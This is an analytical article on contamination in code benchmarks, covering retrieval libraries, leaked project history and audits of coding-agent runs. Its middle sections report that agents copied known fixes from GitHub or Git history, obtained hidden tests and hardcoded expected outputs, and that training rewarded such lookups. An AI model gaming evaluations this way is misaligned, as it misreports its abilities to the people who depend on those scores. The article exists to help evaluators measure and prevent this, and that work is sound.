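| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.9% | 77.4% |

Wang and colleagues gave the models only the problem text, with no instructions, so any text placed before it may have changed how GPT-4o laid out its answer. An evaluator could check this by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones of the same length. Any gain that remained would come from neither leakage nor useful information.

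LiveCodeBench serves as a rough control because Wang and colleagues had no solutions to its problems, so they searched the same store of easy solutions. StarCoder2's pass rate was 1.5% without retrieval and never rose above that with it. Retrieval raised DeepSeekCoder-7B's pass rate from 30.5% to at most 33.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 35.3% to at most 35.8%. The store helped a great deal only on the benchmarks its solutions came from.

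The MBPP results are harder to use. Wang and colleagues give two pass rates for StarCoder2 without retrieval, 10.4% and 2.4%, and don't explain the difference. With BM25 retrieval and the answers excluded, it passed 51.8%, a gain of either 41 or 49 points. Oddly, it passed only 34.8% when the prompt contained the correct solution alone, so solutions to other problems helped it more than the answer did.

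StarCoder2 probably gained on MBPP mainly because it continues text rather than following instructions, and the five solved exercises showed it what kind of text should come next. Near-duplicates among the MBPP problems could explain part of the gain, since excluding a problem's own answer leaves the answers to similar problems in the library. But stronger models should then have gained too, and GPT-3.5 rose by only 1.6 points while DeepSeekCoder-7B fell by 0.8. If the format of the exercises was the main cause, it may also explain most of the 12-point gain on HumanEval without the answers.

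### One dataset as both test and library

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Across Programming Language Silos*, built 13,910 test items, about 1,000 in each of 13 programming languages, and used the items' reference solutions as the retrieval library. A language model wrote the missing solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed the tests. For each problem, the system retrieved three documents from the solutions in one language, and the problem's own answer stayed in the library.

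| Library | Average of three multilingual models | Average of two Python-focused models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 20.9% |
| Same language, with comments | 94.1% | 83.4% |
| Same language, comments removed | 89.7% | 71.5% |
| Another language, with comments | 69.3% | 21.9% |
| Another language, comments removed | 67.0% | 21.3% |

Zhu and colleagues reasonably describe the same-language results as an upper bound. They also report that a same-language library greatly improves code generation, but their experiment cannot support this for ordinary use, where the library rarely contains the exact answer. They never ran the system with each problem's own answer removed, so their results don't show how much the other documents contributed.

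A second experiment gives good evidence that the models were copying. Zhu and colleagues planted small errors in the Python documents, such as a reversed logical operator or an altered constant, and replaced the correct documents in the prompt with these damaged versions. The multilingual models' pass rate on Python fell from 95.3% to an average of 39.4% across four kinds of damage. This was below the 59.1% they scored without retrieval, so the models wrote wrong programs for problems they could have solved unaided. An evaluator could investigate a suspicious gain in the same way, by changing a constant in the retrieved code and checking whether the change appears in the output.

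The experiments also show that deleting answers in the test language is not enough to remove contamination. Solutions in another language raised the multilingual models' pass rate by 11.7 points on average, about a third of the 36.4-point gain from solutions in the same language. The effect depended on how similar the languages were. A JavaScript library raised the pass rate on TypeScript by 28.3 points, which makes sense because TypeScript is JavaScript with added types. A PHP library raised the pass rate on other languages by only 3.3 points.

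### Code from a project's future

In many newer benchmarks, the task is to write a function within an existing project, and the rest of the project serves as the retrieval library. Benchmark builders usually take the project's latest version and remove the target function. The library then still contains code written after the function, which the function's original programmer could not have consulted.

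*HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The developers added the target function in January 2019, but the search returned a similar function from September 2022. The model then wrote the target correctly, perhaps only because of that later code.

To measure the effect, they collected 400 functions, half in Python and half in Java, from pull requests to popular projects. They gave seven models two versions of each project, the latest one and the one at the base commit. In the main comparison the system searched the project for snippets that shared words with the function's description. GPT-4's pass rate on Python was 34.5% with the latest version and 26.5% at the base commit. Results for three other models show how many tasks moved in each direction:

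| Model | Language | Latest version | Base commit | Tasks passed only with latest | Tasks passed only at base commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Python | 32.5% | 25.5% | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Java | 18.0% | 13.0% | 20 | 10 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | Python | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | Java | 15.5% | 11.5% | 13 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Python | 29.0% | 22.0% | 21 | 7 |
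| CodeLlama-7B | Java | 8.5% | 6.0% | 8 | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues report that, across all models and ways of choosing context, the latest version overstated performance by 10.0% to 61.1%. These figures are relative drops in score from the latest version to the base commit. The smallest drop was for CodeLlama-34B, from 30.0% to 27.0%, and the largest was for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on Java, from about 18% to 7%. As a share of the base-commit score, the overstatement is 11% in the first case and about 157% in the second.

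The last column of the table covers the opposite effect, in which searching the latest version hurts because developers have deleted code that would have helped. In a second Django example, from 2015, the project once contained a function very similar to the target, but the developers later removed it, so a search of the latest version could not find it. Across all seven models, 217 attempts succeeded only with the latest version and 61 only at the base commit, so the net inflation understates the leakage. Some of the 61 are probably due to chance, because the models' output is partly random and a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

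Leaked context mattered more for functions that rely on code outside their own class. Pass rates fell by 30.9% on average for these functions and by 14.0% for functions that depend only on their own class, again in relative terms. The 14.0% average is shaky because some of the results behind it rest on very few solved functions. On Java, for example, CodeLlama-7B solved one of the 61 functions that depend only on their own class under both conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested later versions of the project, moving forward from the base commit one release at a time, and the pass rates drifted further from the base-commit score as the project aged.

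The rollback may slightly exaggerate the problem. If a pull request added a function together with the helpers it calls, rolling back to the base commit removes the helpers too, although a programmer would have written them at the same time or already had them. This would most affect functions with many dependencies, so part of the larger drop for those functions may come from missing helpers rather than from lost access to future code.

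### Callers, tests and export lists

Suppose a file defines a function called `save`, and another file calls it and then prints "saved". A benchmark that deletes only the body of `save` leaves behind the call, the import, the tests and perhaps a list of the file's exported names. Automatically deleting the call still leaves the line that prints "saved". *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a code-completion system, shows that these remains help a search agent, a language model that explores the project's files by itself.

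The researchers started from REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects. One AI agent removed each target function, along with its callers and every other trace it could find, while trying to keep the project working. A second agent scored the result from 0 to 5, and the first agent tried again whenever the score was below 4. They then ran their search agent on the cleaned projects and on the ordinary ones, where only the function was missing. A smaller model wrote the code from what the search agent had found.

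| Search agent | Model that wrote the code | Cleaned project | Callers and tests left in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 30.9% | +3.1 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 34.3% | +6.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 24.1% | +3.9 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.7% | 27.1% | +2.4 points |

All four differences have the same sign, but each has a standard error of about 2 points if the runs are independent, so only the 6.3-point gain is clearly distinguishable from noise on its own. The comparison may also mix the effect of contamination with a legitimate benefit from knowing the request. On the cleaned projects, the agent searched in advance, without knowing which function the programmer would want. On the ordinary projects, it searched when the request arrived, as a conventional search does, so it could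 use the function's name and description.

Two other features of the design would make the measured leak too small. The cleaned project is otherwise still the latest version, so it contains later code that does not mention the target. The cleaning also sometimes put part of the answer back. In the worked example from the plotting package seaborn, the agent removed a function called `color_palette` and wrote a new helper for the code that had called it. The helper takes a palette and a number of colours, uses the current colour cycle if there is no palette, and counts the colours if there is no number. The removed function starts with the same steps. Ma and colleagues present the helper as a way to keep the project running without leaking anything, but a search agent that found it would have the start of the solution.

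Leaked code raises a score only if the system can find and use it. Keyword search with BM25 over the ordinary projects, including code that calls the missing function, raised the pass rate of Qwen3-8B from 16.2% to 17.6%. The dense embedding models did no better than no retrieval. The agents gained more from this leftover code because they could follow a call to its source and infer what the missing function had to do. A benchmark that seemed safe with keyword search may therefore need cleaning again before anyone uses it to test an agent.

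Ma and colleagues argue that code calling a function would not exist before the function does. This is often true, but some programmers write the tests first, and others write the call and then ask an assistant to fill in the function, so visible callers are realistic for them. Showing a model the tests that score the benchmark is still a problem, because the model can write code to pass those particular tests.

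### Search models that trained on the test

Even a clean library can give misleading results if the embedding model used for search was trained on the benchmark. A model trained on pairs of problems and solutions from old contests may place those pairs close together because it has memorized them. It would then find relevant code more easily in the experiment than for a new problem.

In *CPRet*, Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in programming-contest problems. They grouped the problems in their collection by release year and tested how well several search models found correct solutions from the problem text. Scores were lower on newer problems until about 2022, then levelled off. Three popular collections of contest problems came out during the years of decline. The researchers then built a test set using only problems released in 2023 or later. SFR-Embedding-Code-2B,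 a strong model, had an NDCG@10 of 75.0 on the older APPS benchmark and 39.6 on the new set.

Leakage alone does not explain that drop. The new set has a different and larger library, with about 41,600 solutions in more than 20 programming languages, so finding the right one may be harder. When Deng and colleagues finetuned the same model on older contest problems, it reached 70.4 on the new set. Much of the gap therefore came from a lack of suitable training, and the comparison by year is better evidence of memorisation.

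They also found that recently released problems can duplicate older ones. They collected about 700 pairs of duplicate problems by searching the discussion forums of two contest platforms, and sorted the pairs into three levels. In an exact match, an accepted solution to one problem passes the other unchanged. In a near match, the solution needs small edits, and in a method match, only its main idea can be reused. A library of past contests may therefore contain solutions to problems that have not been published yet.

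To see whether this affects scores, Deng and colleagues measured how similar each of 388 LiveCodeBench problems released after September 2024 was to the closest earlier problem. Pass rates were higher for problems with a closer match, most clearly at medium difficulty. On the problems with the closest matches, the gap between stronger and weaker settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini nearly vanished. Average similarity was 0.65 for easy problems and 0.63 for hard ones, so the official difficulty labels do not explain the pattern, though familiar problems could still be easier within each label.

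### Cleaning a library step by step

Each of these experiments revealed a leak that the others would have missed, so an evaluator needs several steps. The first three apply to any library, and the next two apply to libraries made from a software project.

1. Delete the answer to every test problem at once, in every programming language. Deleting only the answer to the current problem leaves the others in, including those to similar problems. If the library's builders recorded which document came from which problem, they can delete by record and need no text matching.

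2. Search for near-duplicates with the system's own search method, using each problem's description and then its reference solution as the query. Only documents that rank near the top can reach the prompt, so the evaluator does not have to examine the whole library. For HumanEval, the top five documents from each of five sources make 4,100 pairs, which an LLM judge could read for about $41 at a cent per pair. Deleting a document moves the next one up, so the evaluator has to repeat the search until the top results are clean.

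3. Filter the results at query time if the library changes often or belongs to someone else, as with web search. A program compares each result with the reference solution before it enters the prompt and replaces any match with the next result. Ma and colleagues used a filter on a search agent that could see the true function, because they wanted its help without the answer. The filter dropped passages that matched the function's header or contained typical signs of an implementation. A renamed copy could get through such a filter, so it is a poor substitute for the first two steps.

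4. Roll the project back to the base commit, and apply the same date to everything else in the library, such as documentation, release notes and other projects' copies of the code. Every base commit then needs its own index, but the extra computing is modest because successive versions are mostly identical. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, found that 82% of the passages in the project versions they searched were repeats, so a developer can compute each embedding once and reuse it.

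5. Remove the function's callers, tests, imports, export-list entries and documentation if the benchmark cuts functions out of a finished project. A true rollback makes most of this unnecessary. Afterwards, run the project's remaining tests to make sure it still works, and compare any repair code with the removed function. The tests that score the benchmark should never be in the library.

6. Report the pass rate separately for no retrieval, for each source alone and for all sources together. A run with the answers left in is also useful, as long as the report labels it as a ceiling. Separate figures help other researchers see where a gain comes from, and they can remove one suspicious source without repeating the whole experiment.

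The hardest decision comes in the second step, when the evaluator decides how similar a document must be to count as a duplicate. Removing every document that uses the same method would also remove the worked examples and tutorials that make a library useful and that programmers regularly consult. As with training data, the choice depends on whether the score should predict everyday usefulness or success on unfamiliar problems. An uncontaminated test on unfamiliar problems may be easier to run without a library.

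Near matches are also hard to find. Deng and colleagues finetuned several models to find duplicates of contest problems among about 10,900 candidates. The best finetuned model scored 74.3 on NDCG@10, and the strongest general-purpose model scored 56.6. BM25 got a perfect score on HumanEval by finding copies of the query, so that result does not carry over to paraphrases.

### Leakage checks in practice

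Qin and Xie's benchmark tests only the search stage. Its 427 tasks come from 25 public projects. In most tasks, a system gets a signal from ordinary development work, such as a reviewer's comment or the output of a failing test, and has to find the files a programmer would need to read. In 82 tasks, the right response is to return nothing. Every search runs on the project at the base commit.

Qin and Xie also cleaned the queries, because a description that a developer wrote after fixing a problem can give the solution away. They deleted code changes, the identifiers of the commits that made the fix, the exact paths of the files to find, and text from automatic review tools. They then checked the finished benchmark for four kinds of leak:

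| Check | What a leak would allow |
|---|---|
| Exact path of a target file in the query | The system finds the file by matching its name |
| Raw patch or code change in the query | The system reads the solution directly |
| Identifier of the fixing commit in the query | The system looks up the change, if it has the project's history |
| Automatically generated suggestions or review text | The system reads another tool's analysis of the change |

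All four checks found nothing. File paths are worth checking separately because finding the right file can be a large part of solving a task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 2.3% of 300 SWE-bench tasks without retrieved files and 30.7% when given the files that the developers had edited.

The zeros show only that the cleaning removed what it was meant to remove, because the checks search for the same things. A description that identifies a file without giving its path would pass these checks. Qin and Xie therefore claim only that their benchmark excludes these direct leaks.

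Some information from the future also remains by design. For the tasks that start from a failing test, Qin and Xie ran the developers' later tests on the old code and used the resulting error message as the query. A user might have reported the same error, so the task is realistic, but the message can be more precise than a typical bug report because the test's author already knew the cause. The four checks also don't cover the search models, which may have trained on later versions of the same public projects.

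## Records of coding agents that looked up the fix

A coding agent runs commands, opens files and often browses the web, and the software that runs it can log every step. This log, called a trajectory, shows whether the agent worked out a fix or found an existing one. It is more direct evidence of retrieval than a difference between two pass rates, but someone still has to read it and decide what counts as finding the answer.

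### Why fixed bugs are exposed

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it use bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects. Setting a project back to the base commit restores the old files, but later commits, including the one with the reference solution, can remain in the Git history. An agent that reads this history can therefore find the fix despite the kind of rollback that *HumanEvo* relied on. The fix is also on GitHub and in later releases of the software, so the web can act as a retrieval library just as the history does.

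The test environment can also contain finished code in other places. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes models that copied missing functions from build files and a second copy of the source code. The developers saw this in training and on public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, measured how often coding agents look up known fixes. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A language model read 731 trajectories of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. It saw each task and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix.

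Of the successful runs, 63% were judged to have looked up the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history.

Jain then repeated the test with two restrictions. A single new commit replaced each project's history until scoring, and the agent could reach nothing on the network except a list of package registries, which supply the components a program needs. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the results at each model's highest setting were:

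| Model | Open access | Restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Restricting access shrank Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access. Jain tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting, and Composer ranked ninth with open access and last with restricted access.

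Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, which competes with the other models, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Composer's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell more than any other model's, a result a vendor would be unlikely to want to publish. Jain also says that Cursor no longer considers Composer's ordinary score on that benchmark reliable.

The 63% figure is weaker evidence than the drop in scores. Jain does not report checking the judge against human readers, and models can be too quick to see leakage. Scale AI, which makes SWE-Bench Pro, had engineers review an AI audit of its task descriptions. The engineers rejected 26 of the audit's flags for solution leakage, more than for any other defect. The frequency of lookups also depends on the prompt, as Jain saw more attempts when the instructions told the agent to keep working without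 stopping.

The drop in scores does not depend on the judge, but some of it may come from losing legitimate help. A programmer can read documentation online, study a component's code, or check why a line changed two years ago, and the restricted agents could do little of this. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that the restrictions themselves lower scores only slightly, unless Opus 4.6 used the web less.

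### What the lookups were worth

An agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write it without looking it up. An evaluator can estimate how often this is true by blocking access to the sources and running the model again.

Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks with open access, and the judge attributed about 401 of those passes to retrieval. With restricted access, it passed about 534 tasks (73.0%). Assuming that these included the other 236 tasks it had passed with open access, Opus solved roughly 300 of the 401 tasks, or about three quarters, without the fix.

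*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). The paper also cites a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Those 15 are a rough estimate of how many results change by chance, so chance explains little of the loss.

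The remaining loss still overstates the agents' lack of skill, because many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty. In one task that OpenAI describes, the description specified one leading space in a line of text, but the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the description would fail, while one that copied the merged fix would pass. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something the description never mentioned. They repaired 119 and discarded 22.

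Jain concludes that newer models look up answers far more often than older ones, but Claude Opus 5, a newer model, seldom searched for code on the repaired benchmark. With the network open, only 32 of its 642 runs (5.0%) contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own project. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the tasks. Clearer descriptions may have given it less reason to search, though the developers had also removed the fixes from the project histories.

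The tiny loss for Opus 4.6 also seems to conflict with an audit by Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each read the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. A summary of a Datacurve talk from AI Engineer (2026) gives rates for attempts to recover a fix from the history, but not the number of runs behind them: 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Both audits' findings on Opus 4.6 could be correct, since reading the answer to a task it could already solve would not raise its score.

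The zero for GPT models covers only project histories. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a test in which GPT-5.4 was supposed to extract the moves of a computer game from a video but searched a website for players' records instead.

### Training that rewards lookups

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its code passes the tests, however it got the code. One of Poolside's models jumped about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of such training, to about 64%, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. Adams and colleagues traced the jump to fixes left in the project histories. In an experiment in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-32B tried to read later commits increasingly often as it trained on uncorrected tasks. The developers counted keywords in the trajectories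 that suggested such attempts, so their count includes failed ones.

Alibaba's Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious steps. The monitor covered lookups of the fix and other shortcuts, such as tampering with tests. Adding the team's figures for flagged and unflagged successes gives the ordinary pass rate:

| Benchmark | Training | Pass rate | Passes with no flagged step |
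|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No monitor | 77.8% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Monitor | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No monitor | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Monitor | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No monitor | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Monitor | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On all three benchmarks, a developer who looked only at pass rates would choose the model trained without the monitor. The last column probably exaggerates the benefit of monitoring, because it counts every flagged success as a failure, including tasks the model could have solved alone. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it did not recognise.

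The Qwen team's training data also show that reading a project's history is not proof of cheating. The team had already deleted the later commits, but the agent still searched the history in 21.1% of runs. Those runs passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). The agent retrieved an actual solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72.3% of those passed.

### Three levels of search-time contamination

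Researchers studying agents that answer questions by searching the web call this problem search-time contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide it into three levels. They tested agents on six medical benchmarks, but their scheme also fits code:

| Level | In a medical benchmark | In a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results point to a page about the benchmark | The agent learns that the task comes from a benchmark, or that developers have already fixed the bug |
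| Question context | A page contains the question or its source, without the answer | A page shows the discussion of the bug or which files the fix changed |
| Explicit answer | A page contains the question and the answer | The merged fix, a later version of the file, or a copy of the benchmark with its solutions |

Jain illustrates the first level with a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the test environment, which was newer than the fix. The bug did not appear, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and began to look for the fix.

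Wang, Zhang and colleagues detected metadata leaks by matching web addresses against a list of patterns. For question context, they measured the longest passage that a page shared with the question. A language model then judged whether the page gave the answer. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, the model found 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false alarms.

Only explicit answers consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent's searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% on the turn when it found an answer and 79% on the next turn. It got 90.2% of questions right when it saw no contamination, 84.4% when it saw only metadata, and 61.7% when it saw the question's context without the answer. The lower scores are probably due to harder questions rather than the context itself, because an agent searches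 longer on hard questions and so comes across more contaminated pages.

Here too, frequent leaks did not necessarily mean large gains. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam benchmark. Its accuracy was already 97% without web search, so the leaks could raise it only slightly, and it was 99% with search.

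The middle level probably matters more for code than for medicine, since GPT-4o did far better on SWE-bench when it received the files that the developers had edited. A page that lists those files without showing their new contents would count only as question context. Hidden tests are harder to classify because they don't contain the fix but can raise an agent's score as much as the answer would. One agent that Jain describes obtained them and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

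The scheme leaves unclear how to treat related work. In another of Poolside's examples, an agent had to reproduce an image-rendering program and found a similar small program on its author's website. Adams and colleagues do not call this outright cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is a basic engineering skill.

### Isolating the test environment

SWE-bench's maintainers responded by removing later history from the official environments, and did further clean-up in early 2026. Cursor's copies of the environments predated the removal, so part of the drop on SWE-bench Multilingual may come from a leak that the corrected versions no longer have. The same kind of leak also affected two related benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench.

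In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) also checked past submissions for exact copies of the reference solutions. On average, 6.7% of the patches submitted for SWE-bench Verified matched. No submission exceeded 13% except one at 78.7%, which was caused by an upload error. The maintainers plan to ask for an explanation whenever more than 20% match. The check is useful for detecting wholesale copying, but it requires every edited block to match, including the unchanged lines around it, so it misses an agent that copies a fix and alters one line.

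Evaluators have chosen different ways to seal the environment. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes its method in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and the research group Epoch AI does so in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*:

| Evaluator | Project history | Network during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | One new commit; the original returns for scoring | Listed package registries only |
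| CAIS | One new commit; the original returns for scoring | Open, with GitHub blocked |
| Epoch AI | Everything after the original issue removed | None |
| Scale AI (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | The fix removed | Connection to the model only |

Epoch AI's treatment of version history seems the best compromise, because an agent can still learn why the old code looks as it does. Limiting network access to a short list of permitted addresses is safer than blocking a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can list every site that holds a copy of a public project. CAIS warns that its own fixes may be incomplete. Scale AI also applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.

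Closing the network is impractical for tasks that need downloads, and Poolside objects that it also removes an ability users want. Its researchers told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the history, which made lookups less common but did not stop them. The instruction still made the results easier to interpret, because the remaining lookups could no longer be blamed on an ambiguous task.

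Another approach is to write tasks that have no public fix. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 new tasks in 91 active public projects, and its creators never submit their solutions to those projects. Epoch AI notes that agents attempting the tasks also have no internet access. Even an agent that could search the web or the project's history would find no solution unless someone published one.

Sealing the environment cannot remove a fix that a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their benchmark, whose fixes are older than the models they tested.

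## Inferring contamination when the training data are closed

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search them for a benchmark's solutions, as researchers did with Olmo 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs, so outsiders can only test these companies' models and infer from the answers what they trained on. Some compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. Others try to get the model to produce details it could know only from memory.

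### Comparing scores by date

A model cannot have trained on problems published after its training cutoff, so if its pass rate falls sharply at that date, it may have seen the older problems. Jain and colleagues plotted monthly pass rates on LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems from May 2023 to February 2024. DeepSeek's 33B coding model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, shortly before the model came out. GPT-4o did worse on problems released from November 2023 onward, the month of its official cutoff.

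Neither model dropped much on problems from the other contest sites, and the other models in the comparison had no drop like DeepSeek's. A general rise in difficulty would probably have affected those too, so leaked LeetCode problems are the likelier cause.

An earlier study used the cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, September 2021. Informal tests in early 2023 had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with 8,116 Codeforces problems. They counted how often public GitHub projects mentioned each problem, reasoning that a model which had learned from copies would do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before its cutoff. They then fitted a regression of the form

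pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub mentions) × released after cutoff,

which estimates the effects of difficulty and of mentions separately for old and new problems.

Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the effect was 0.0%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the effects were 2.5% before and a statistically insignificant 1.4% after. Harder new problems distort this comparison less than a comparison of average scores, because extra difficulty lowers scores without obviously changing whether popular problems do better. The effect is small, though, since a 4.5% increase in odds would lift a 30% pass rate to about 31%.

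On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are mostly single numbers, the effect of mentions on GPT-4 before the cutoff was larger, at 47.8%. Neither model solved any of the 72 later puzzles, so the regression could not estimate an effect after the cutoff.

### Newly written problems

HumanEval and MBPP each came out all at once, so nobody can split them by date. Matton and colleagues instead wrote 161 new Python problems in the same style, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). Annotators with experience of programming contests invented problems or adapted ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online, and checked that a web search did not turn up the result. All 28 models in the comparison scored lower on LBPP than on either older benchmark:

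| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 48% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 80% | 53% | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% | 8 | 14 |

The drops are weak evidence of leakage because the problems are harder on purpose. Annotators had to write problems that a strong in-house model could not solve, and reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

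Matton and colleagues see the changes in rank as a possible sign of overfitting. Rank is a better guide than the drop in score, since harder problems lower every model's score. For example, Codestral matched GPT-4 on HumanEval but trailed it by 13 points on LBPP. However, it also trailed GPT-4 by 32 points on MBPP, which is as public as HumanEval, so rankings can also change between two leaked benchmarks.

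Their finetuning test is more convincing. They added evol-instruct, a synthetic set with many prompts close to HumanEval's, to the finetuning data of a Cohere model. The model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, and did not change on LBPP. LBPP's difficulty matters less here because the test compares two versions of one model, but it still matters somewhat, since practice on easy exercises may help only with easy problems.

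### Fresh GitHub tasks

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the supply of new problems for coding agents. Their pipeline collects recently fixed issues from Python projects on GitHub, uses a language model to work out how to install each project, and keeps a task only if the developers' fix makes failing tests pass without breaking others. The benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. They ran every model five times with the same simple agent:

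| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some scores in the middle column. They also warn that some of their own tasks may be unclear or unsolvable, which would lower the scores in the right column. Engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified for such faults, whereas SWE-rebench relies on a finetuned model that judged the correctness of tests with 67% accuracy.

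The two DeepSeek versions give a cleaner comparison, because both were tested on the same tasks. The newer version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 0.6 on the fresh tasks, as one would expect if the extra training had included material on the public benchmark. But the newer version also gained 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025, so some of the improvement was probably real.

### Separating leakage from difficulty

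Old and new problems can differ in many ways besides leakage, and comparing average scores does not separate the effects of these differences. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* using forecasting questions, which ask a model to predict an event. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. They attribute this to models knowing more about the months close to their cutoff, which is legitimate knowledge.

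Contest problems depend much less on current events, but changes in their difficulty or style could have the same effect. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from such differences, however many questions the evaluator adds. If a model passes 60% of the old problems, its pass rate on them without leakage could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Narrowing this range requires an outside reference, and they propose two.

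A sudden drop in a model's score at its training cutoff points to leakage, because problem difficulty and background knowledge change gradually while memorised answers stop at the cutoff. Measuring this drop for code needs many problems published in the weeks on either side of the cutoff. The estimate would also be too low, since a problem published a week before the cutoff has had little time to spread across the web.

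The other reference is a control model that cannot have seen any of the problems. If old problems are simply easier, the control will do better on them too:

leakage = (target's old score − target's new score) − (control's old score − control's new score).

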